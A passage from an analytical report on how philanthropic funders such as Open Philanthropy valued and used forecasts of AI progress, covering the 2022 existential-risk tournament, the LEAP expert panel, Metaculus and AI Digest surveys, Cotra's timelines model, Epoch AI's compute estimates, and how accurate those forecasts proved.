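| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable cases from the past give a starting estimate of the risk of an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably not an existential danger |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Allowing for uncertainty about each step in the case for AI risk lowers the estimate |

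Only the essay on financial markets was mainly about timing. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for its report on the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Open Philanthropy called the report the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. The institute had not entered the contest, and Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament specifically.

Open Philanthropy did not publish the judges' estimates from before and after the contest. When a reader asked how far its views had moved, Schukraft said that the staff held a range of opinions and that the winning essays had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the contest had asked for challenges.

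Readers found it hard to tell what the judges had learned. The essay on financial markets argued that real interest rates would be higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had published a rebuttal and did not understand why the judges rated the essay so highly. Another reader, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that interest rates might even fall if news of advanced AI made people more eager to invest. Mowshowitz also warned that most of the effort put into the contest would be wasted, because nobody outside the panel knew which arguments the judges had accepted.

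The contest may have been worth funding despite the lack of movement in the judges' estimates. A funder has to value information before it knows the answer, and a fair chance of a large surprise can be worth paying for even if no surprise comes. The prizes were also cheap for an organisation of this size. To find out whether such contests are worth repeating, a funder needs to record how far each judge's estimates moved and whether any grant changed as a result.

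### A dollar value for Metaculus questions

Few people have tried to estimate the value of particular forecasts. The newsletter writer Nuño Sempere tried in *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions*, an October 2021 post on the personal blog Measure is unceasing. Sempere rated a random sample of 200 Metaculus questions on how likely each was to affect a decision, how well it suited forecasters, and how much was at stake. The overall score was the product of the three ratings, so a question that could not affect any decision scored zero.

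By this measure, most questions had little value. Some were too narrow to affect anyone's plans, such as the winning time in the women's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Others concerned events too large for Metaculus's readers to influence, such as whether Israel will recognise Palestine by 2070. Sempere noticed a tension between the ratings, because small organisations are easier to influence but their actions matter less.

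Ten of the 200 questions received the highest score. Sempere supposed, for the sake of argument, that good forecasts on each of them were worth about $2,000 a year. Metaculus had 1,818 questions with more than ten predictions, and Sempere assumed that the best questions supplied 80% of the total value:

$2,000 × 10 × (1,818 / 200) / 0.8 ≈ $227,000 a year

Sempere rounded this to $225,000. Open Philanthropy's grants to Metaculus between 2019 and 2025 averaged nearly $2 million a year, almost nine times as much. Sempere's figure excludes some possible benefits, such as having a community of practised forecasters ready when an emergency like the Covid pandemic begins.

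The result also depends almost entirely on the $2,000, which was a guess. If good forecasts on each top question were worth about $17,500 a year, the total would match the grants. Forecasts on a question would be worth that much if they made one $1.75 million grant a year 1% more effective. To know whether this happened, a funder would have to ask its grantmakers which questions they had used.

Sempere proposed that effective altruists estimate what they would be willing to pay for each question and give that amount to Metaculus and its forecasters. This would have given Metaculus a reason to write questions that somebody needed answered, rather than questions its users enjoyed.

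### Scoring questions by how much they would change minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study funded by Open Philanthropy, looked for nearer-term events that would reveal the most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The institute asked forecasters how much they would learn from the answer to each candidate question.

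The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the risk of extinction and then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. Staff turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what they would think the risk of extinction was if it happened and if it did not.

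With c for the event and U for extinction, the score for a question was

P(c) × D[P(U given c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U given not c), P(U)]

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An event that would greatly change a forecaster's opinion but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score.

People who are already nearly certain have little left to learn, so raw scores would make every question look useless to them. The researchers therefore divided each score by what the person would gain from being told whether extinction will happen, which is the most they could learn. The result is the share of the person's uncertainty that answering the question would remove on average. For example, suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and sees a 10% chance of some warning event. If the event would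 raise the estimate to 5.5% and its absence would lower it to 0.5%, the question of whether the event will happen scores about 11%.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their own questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. These are some of the average scores from the superforecasters:

| Question | Origin | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
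| Will AI systems deprive many people in a country of assets, votes or free movement by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence? | Platform | 0.28% |
| Will a computer pass the Turing test set out in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor? | Platform | 0.27% |
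| A question about language models playing chess | Platform | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than every platform question. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). The gap was slightly larger for questions resolving later, but not statistically significant.

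The evidence is limited. Only seven superforecasters rated the platform questions, and the researchers advise against treating the comparison as decisive. The platforms' users had not been trying to write questions about extinction, so their questions were easy to improve on. The method also takes a lot of work, and experts were happy to suggest questions but much less willing to rate them.

The scores depended heavily on who gave them. One question combined high investment in AI with signs of poor safety by 2070. Its answer would remove 0.54% of the uncertainty for the superforecasters but 10.19% for a small group of experts worried about AI. A funder who shares the experts' outlook would therefore want different forecasts from one who shares the superforecasters'.

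The bigger problem for a funder is that the researchers' "value of information" measures changes in belief, which may not change any decision. In the worked example, the forecasters who are right 55% of the time would remove about 0.7% of the funder's uncertainty about timelines. That is more than the superforecasters expected to learn about extinction from any of the ten platform questions, but the forecasts are still worth nothing to the funder because its grant stays the same. A funder could use the institute's scores to shortlist promising questions, but to find out which are worth paying for, it would also have to account for the grants it could make and their payoffs.

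Good questions also need forecasters. In August 2024 the institute posted some of its most informative questions online, partly to see whether anyone would answer them, because the researchers suspected that complex questions were less fun. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists ten questions, in a series that stays open until July 2100. The highest-scoring question in the study may not resolve until 2050, so a funder would have only forecasts of the answer until then.

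### Calculations for other grants

Coefficient Giving routinely makes rough calculations of what its global health and wellbeing grants will achieve. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the basic formula:

Social return = benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success / cost

Staff measure benefits in a common unit, the value of one extra dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. They generally look for a return of slightly more than 2,000 units for each dollar spent. Hickman adds that they consider things that are hard to model, such as a grantee's record and what they will learn from the grant.

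Coefficient Giving says its methods for judging cost-effectiveness are most developed in global health and wellbeing. No funder appears to have published a cost-effectiveness calculation for a grant to Epoch AI, Metaculus, AI Impacts or the Forecasting Research Institute. The public grant records list each grant's amount and purpose but include no estimate of how much it will improve anyone's decisions.

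Researchers who wanted funding for such work have explained why the value of the information is hard to estimate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which members of Founders Pledge funded, models the usefulness of a forecast as its accuracy multiplied by how early it arrives. Forecasts of the near future are more accurate but leave less time to act. The paper uses two guessed rates at which accuracy declines with distance. At the faster rate, forecasts retain about 24% of their initial accuracy at 25 years, and the most useful ones look 5 to 10 years ahead. At the slower rate, they retain about 59%, and the most useful ones look 20 to 40 years ahead.

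Karger and colleagues suspected that sponsors would most like to know how much a forecasting tournament improves policymakers' chances of choosing the right policy. They called this "the ultimate elusive metric", because it depends on which options policymakers consider feasible, how they judge the benefits, and how much a new probability would change that judgment. They still said even modest gains in information would have a "massive" expected value in lives saved. Since they could not estimate how often better forecasts lead to better policies, that claim is based mainly on the size of the disasters.

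A foundation can estimate the value of this information better than an outside researcher can, because it knows its own options. It can also work backwards from its standard for grants. Open Philanthropy said a key purpose of its rough calculations was to find out what would have to be true for a grant to meet that standard. A $1 million research grant meets the standard if it adds as much value as $1 million of ordinary grants would. If the research could affect $100 million of other grants, it has to make them 1% more effective. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that staff will act on it, the improvement has to be 10% when they do.

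The calculation should also allow for what would have happened without the grant. Hickman's guide assumes by default that a grant brings a benefit forward by five years. If another organisation would have published the same data two years later, the funder should count only the improvement in grants made during those two years.

A funder can get most of these figures. It knows what the research cost and the size of the budgets the research might affect. To complete the calculation, its staff would have to record which grants they changed because of a forecast and what they would have funded otherwise.

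## Whether the forecasts and trend estimates were accurate enough to act on

Enough philanthropically funded forecasts have now resolved to compare them with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities and revenue would grow. Superforecasters made larger errors about AI than specialists did in the first few years, but the two groups have since moved closer together. Trend estimates have generally been more accurate, although estimates of the computing power used for leading models were too high for at least one company.

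### The first contests on AI progress

Open Philanthropy itself scored one of the earliest sets of forecasts it paid for, which it commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 on 111 questions about AI. The questions covered computing hardware, numbers of research papers, the market value of technology companies, and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias, but this was because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers.

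About 70% of the forecasts beat a baseline that spread probability evenly over the range of possible answers. The average score was 0.70, where the baseline scores zero, compared with 2.17 for all similar questions on Metaculus, even though this set carried prize money. Questions with more forecasters did not get better forecasts. Prieto also found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate on questions that took about two years to settle than on those that took less than one.

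Some of these errors would have done a funder little harm. Several hardware questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations rather than AI, and the number of new papers in a few months depends partly on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions came closest to measuring what AI could do, and the forecasters were too cautious on those.

A contest that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters thought it very unlikely that models would reach the scores they later did on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The superforecasters on Hypermind were furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. In the second year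 the machine-learning researchers improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. By mid-2023, funders had two separate warnings that skilled generalists were underestimating AI.

### The tournament on threats to humanity

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament worked through 172 questions in four stages. After months of argument, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the median as 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk said 2%, and people who study existential risk in general said 4.75%. Because there were few AI experts, their median has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.49% to 10%.

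Nobody can score those estimates, but the institute has scored 38 of the shorter-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI systems did achieve:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
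| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The results were not independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. If they count as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

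The experts may also have been right about AI partly by luck. Experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did in climate technology, which made them less accurate. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, in which case their AI forecasts will be a good guide only while AI keeps advancing quickly.

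Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

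The institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose estimates of long-term risk to trust, but it found almost no relationship between forecasters' accuracy and their concern about extinction. This is a serious problem for funders because the experts' estimate of the risk from AI is eight times the superforecasters'. A grant that would remove a tenth of the risk is therefore worth eight times as much if the experts are right, and the tournament gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

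### The expert panel's early results

The institute designed its newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to produce forecasts that can be checked sooner. The second wave, in August and September 2025, drew answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

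One question in that wave was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution, with a computer-checked proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow.

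One miss at 10% proves little by itself, but the panelists' written reasons are more revealing. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. They had the right problem and nearly the right date, though a different company solved it first. One sceptic cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Other sceptics pointed out that the rules require at least two years between publication and award. A funder who saw only the 10% would not have known that these sceptics were partly forecasting how fast a prize committee works.

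In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), panel member Benjamin Todd compares some of the panel's other forecasts with what happened. Todd recalls predicting that the best model would score 32% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was also well above average, but a model had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

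Errors in FrontierMath complicate the first comparison. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may account for some of the rise from 40% to 94%. The panel's forecasts were still too low, because models had exceeded them before the update.

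Forecasts made in spring 2026 went out of date even faster. METR measures the longest software task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the panel's eighth wave opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

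Todd's tally is by one panelist and covers selected questions, and some of the forecasts in it were about right. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and it has had none. The typical forecast for the share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 was 4%, and the actual share was 5.7%. The panel therefore made larger errors about what AI could do than about how quickly the economy would respond.

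The superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. Between the first and eighth waves, they raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, on a scale that ranks technologies by importance. By the eighth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. By then, a funder who still trusted AI experts over superforecasters because of the 2022 tournament might have been wrong to do so.

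One widely noticed figure from the panel was wrong for a different reason. The institute's first report said that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower would answer 23%, as would an expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" and the second sees a 23% chance, so nobody can recover a probability from the answers. The institute corrected its wording in November 2025, according to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

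### Revenue and risk in the 2025 survey

Forecasters who already expect rapid progress should be less prone to underestimate it. AI Digest, a website about AI, tested such a group when it invited its readers and followers to forecast the year 2025. Of the 421 who took part, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

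| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
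| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Some forecasters who guessed low on Cybench had not looked at the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because skill at computer security also suggests skill at attacking computers.

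The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the starting figure that AI Digest supplied used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies were probably earning at an annual rate of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew almost fivefold.

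Later revenue forecasts were still too low, but by less. Superforecasters on the institute's panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a deliberately aggressive scenario, put the largest AI company's annual rate at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may have been too high.

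The respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its published ratings of the dangers from its models. They gave 60% for computer security, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the score for always saying 50%. Three questions are too few to judge skill, but the forecast that mattered most to a funder, the one on weapons, was the furthest from the outcome.

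Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on near-term questions than the others. As in the 2022 tournament, near-term accuracy did not help in choosing between long-term views.

### Dates for human-level AI

Estimates of when AI will match or surpass people in general, the funders' largest question, span several decades. They do not all refer to the same milestone.

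| Source | Year made | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| Cotra's revision | 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
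| Metaculus forecasters | 2023 | General AI | 2039 |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2025 | General AI | 2031 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | 2026 | AGI, in the judgment of most panelists | 2050, if by 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | 2026 | AGI, in the judgment of most panelists | 2047, if by 2100 |

The panel's dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20% moves the experts' 50% date later, to the late 2050s.

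AI Impacts has the longest survey series. It received 738 responses in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and more than 1,000 in 2024. For the 2023 round, its staff wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered payment and sent many reminders, and 15% of those contacted took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the rate was somewhat higher in 2016. A low response rate would bias the results if people worried about AI were more likely to answer. To test this, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought very little about the social effects of very advanced AI. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

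The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. AI Impacts asked some people when the chance of human-level machines would reach 50%, and asked others how likely such machines were by certain fixed years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's a wait of 34. This difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Because AI Impacts used the same wording in both rounds, the shift is better evidence than the date from either round. Researchers' expectations barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved sharply within fourteen months, during which ChatGPT came out. Adamczewski (2024) writes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and how they combine the curves.

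The surveys include narrower milestones that can be checked against events. In December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem came 28 years earlier. Forecasts have also erred in the other direction. Researchers in later rounds gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, which suggests they thought the first group had been too optimistic. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates and not to act on the exact numbers.

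### How Cotra's calculation has aged

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is the main attempt to calculate a date for transformative AI instead of asking people for one. Cotra started from an estimate that the brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, or about a billion seconds. This total is one guess at the computation needed to train a comparable machine. Cotra also considered a much higher figure, the roughly 10⁴¹ operations performed by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra put most weight on estimates between the two, which were based on how much data an artificial network with about the brain's capacity would need for training.

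These amounts were based on 2020 algorithms. Cotra then projected how algorithms, hardware prices and budgets would change, to estimate the probability for each year that someone could afford to train transformative AI. That probability passed 50% in about 2050, or 2052 in the version that Grace and colleagues quote. In 2022 Cotra brought her personal median forward to 2040.

As of December 2026, AI has not had effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, so neither date has been proved wrong. But the rate of algorithmic progress assumed in the report looks much too slow. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed roughly every two to three years, for a total gain of four to eight times from 2020 to 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which Epoch AI produced with researchers from Google DeepMind, put the gain at about sixfold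 a year. Over six years that would come to more than 40,000 times. The sixfold figure is uncertain and may not apply to the whole period, but even a threefold annual gain would come to about 700 times over six years.

The most recent forecasts from people who study this question full-time also give an earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said they all thought an AI system better than the best human AI researchers would more likely than not arrive during 2027. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution. Such a system would not automatically count as transformative, since it might take years to affect the wider economy. But if they are right, both of Cotra's medians will probably turn out too late, the first by much more than the second.

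Cotra's report still did better than the other four formal models that Grace and colleagues list, because it gave the earliest date. The next earliest date, 2064, came from a model that estimated when engineers could simulate a whole brain, and the other three gave dates after 2100. Cotra also came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, so her short-term judgment has been good. A funder who relied on her report would have expected too late a date, but not as late as one who relied on the other models or on the AI researchers surveyed in 2022.

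### Epoch AI's measurements

Epoch AI's estimates are easier to correct than a forecast for the 2040s, because new data arrive every few months. Some are easier to check directly than others. Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centres through satellite images and building permits, which outsiders can inspect, but it has to infer how much computation a company used in a secret training run.

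On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities.

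Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year, the largest models of March 2026 would have needed roughly 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, at least 13 times as many as most of that year's Claude models used. The trend may still hold, because Epoch AI was describing the largest models across the whole industry and other companies may have used far more compute than Anthropic. But the gap means that training compute has become a poorer guide to which models are the most capable.

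Epoch AI's measurements of AI ability have a better record. In October 2025 it launched the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines several dozen benchmarks into a single scale. The index helped Epoch spot a possible acceleration around April 2024. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. His own forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one, and were too low because the faster trend continued. Extending the new trend would have produced more accurate forecasts.

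It is too early to judge the longer extrapolations. In a 2025 report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI concluded that developers could probably overcome each of the shortages that might stop the growth of AI training before 2030, whether of money, electricity, chips or data. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, which fits that conclusion. Epoch AI has also published a model of the whole economy in which AI leads to explosive growth and investors put more than a fifth of annual output back into AI. Events so far have not tested that model, and Epoch AI says it still needs to fit the model to real data before the model can make realistic predictions.

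### Paying people when AI can forecast

The announcement in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench raises the question of whether funders should still pay people to forecast. Results from Metaculus also suggest that AI is catching up with human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI programs by an average of 20 points per question. In the contest that ran from January to April 2026, the margin was 1.25 points over 99 questions, which Metaculus considered too small to distinguish from chance.

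Individual professionals kept a clearer advantage, with nine of the ten outscoring every individual AI program in the spring contest. The comparison between teams matters more to a funder, though, because combining several programs costs very little. Metaculus found that teams of two to ten good programs did about equally well, and that adding dozens of weaker ones made the forecasts worse.

Some earlier announcements that AI had caught up deserve less trust. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that several papers tested AI on questions whose answers were already known, so the answers could have leaked into the material the programs read. Metaculus avoids this by asking about events that have not happened yet. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of superforecasters on when AI would beat them on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said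 About ForecastBench* objected that the institute's summary made them sound more bullish than they were. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer.

These contests mostly involve events a few weeks or months away, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. They do not show that AI is better than people at forecasting AI, and there is a reason to doubt that it is. Metaculus instructs its own programs that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo", because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, but superforecasters with the same habit underestimated AI for years. But the leading programs may work differently, as none of the programs with these instructions reached the top ten in the spring contest.

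Funders therefore have little reason to keep paying crowds to answer ordinary short-term questions. They still have a reason to pay small groups of professionals, to provide a standard for testing the AI programs. Expert panels would also remain useful even if AI forecasts improved, because they record what economists, computer scientists and policy staff believe, and those beliefs affect what governments and companies do whether or not they are accurate.

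### Errors that could have changed a grant

A funder can correct for a bias if it knows the direction. By mid-2023, Open Philanthropy's own analysis showed that forecasters were underestimating benchmark progress, and from then on, raising such forecasts by default would usually have made them more accurate. It was not safe to do this mechanically, because respondents to the 2025 survey forecast nearly the right score for FrontierMath and too high a score for SWE-bench Verified, and raising either forecast would have made it worse.

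Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had made some of the most accurate predictions, though they were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Funders had good reason to discount these predictions because the companies use them to raise money, but forecasts from a neutral panel would have been less accurate.

A funder who relied on the underestimates of AI's abilities would have favoured work that takes many years to produce results. Someone who believed the 50% date of 2060 given by researchers surveyed in 2022 could reasonably have paid for doctoral programmes and postponed preparations for the late 2020s. The mistake about weapons could have done harm within a year. A funder who accepted the 30% forecast might have delayed spending on DNA screening until the danger looked more likely, and OpenAI raised its rating before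 the year ended.

Overestimates could mislead too. The 2025 respondents expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there turned out to be. A funder who agreed with them might have counted on public pressure to produce AI laws and paid for less advocacy. Overestimates of training compute matter because some proposed regulations would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. If capable models need less computation than outsiders thought, more companies and countries can also afford to build them, which makes the spread of dangerous abilities a more urgent problem.

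Trend data were the better guide to what AI would be able to do within a year or two, and people who ignored them made avoidable mistakes. The data were less useful for revenue, where growth suddenly outpaced the trend. Funders also cannot use trend data alone to predict how a benchmark score will translate into jobs lost or weapons built. Such predictions require judgment, and their record is short and mixed.

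Nobody can yet score forecasts of the date of transformative AI or the chance of a catastrophe, the estimates that would matter most to a funder's choice of causes. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

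## Whether funders changed their own spending because of the research

Suppose a foundation commissions a report on AI timelines, and a year later it stops funding doctoral scholarships and starts funding tests of existing models. The report may have led to the change, but the foundation's staff may also have tried ChatGPT and drawn their own conclusions. The table lists, from weakest to strongest, the evidence that could show whether the report influenced the decision.

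| Evidence | What it would look like | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | A grantmaker says the report helped | Praise costs nothing, and a helpful report may leave every grant as it was |
| Timing | The scholarships end soon after the report comes out | Another event may explain the change |
| Stated reason | Staff cite the report's finding when they explain the change | They may have made the decision before they found the citation |
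| Dependence | Staff had planned to renew the scholarships and dropped them because of the finding | People may misremember their earlier plans |

Evidence that research changed a funder's spending is rare because outsiders seldom learn what the funder would otherwise have done. Open Philanthropy originally hoped to publish which grants it turned down and why. Ajeya Cotra, who joined in 2016, told 80,000 Hours that the organization gave up on this early and became more guarded as its AI work attracted opponents.

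### Epoch AI's numbers in a funder's timelines

Luke Muehlhauser, now Coefficient Giving's managing director for AI governance and policy, has given the clearest statement that trend research informs its strategy. When Epoch AI surveyed its users in 2025, he called timelines "a key crux" for Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking, meaning a question whose answer would change the strategy. His colleagues were updating their analysis of timelines and had often taken its parameter values from Epoch AI's reports.

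Suppose analysts think transformative AI will need a thousand times more training compute than today's largest model. Reaching that level would take 5.0 years if compute grows fourfold a year and 6.3 years if it grows threefold. Better data on the growth rate could therefore move the estimated date by about 16 months, which matters for work that takes years, such as doctorates.

On the scale above, this is testimony. Muehlhauser described what went into an analysis but did not name a grant that resulted from it. Epoch AI published his comment in a report that asked donors for $3 million. Epoch AI and Open Philanthropy also have close ties. Two of Epoch AI's four board members, Cotra and Tom Davidson, wrote reports on AI's course for Open Philanthropy. Still, Muehlhauser had less reason to flatter than most people who endorse a charity, since his employer funds Epoch AI.

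### The tournament and the call for benchmarks

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents, which are language models set up to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project and had awarded $25 million by the time it closed the call in July 2024.

Open Philanthropy cited the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament twice in explaining why it wanted these benchmarks. It first cited the tournament to support the point that debate rarely leads people to agree about AI. Participants broadly agreed about how fast benchmark scores would rise but continued to disagree about the danger. The second citation was about a follow-up project between sceptical and worried forecasters, which gave preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests could change people's minds.

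The terms of the call reflect this reasoning. Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would make a sceptic reconsider and a low score would reassure someone who expected disaster soon. It preferred tasks from real professions, with the hardest tasks taking a human expert at least several hours. It also wanted partial credit, so that progress would show up gradually. It excluded question-and-answer tests such as MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks whose scores the tournament's participants had forecast.

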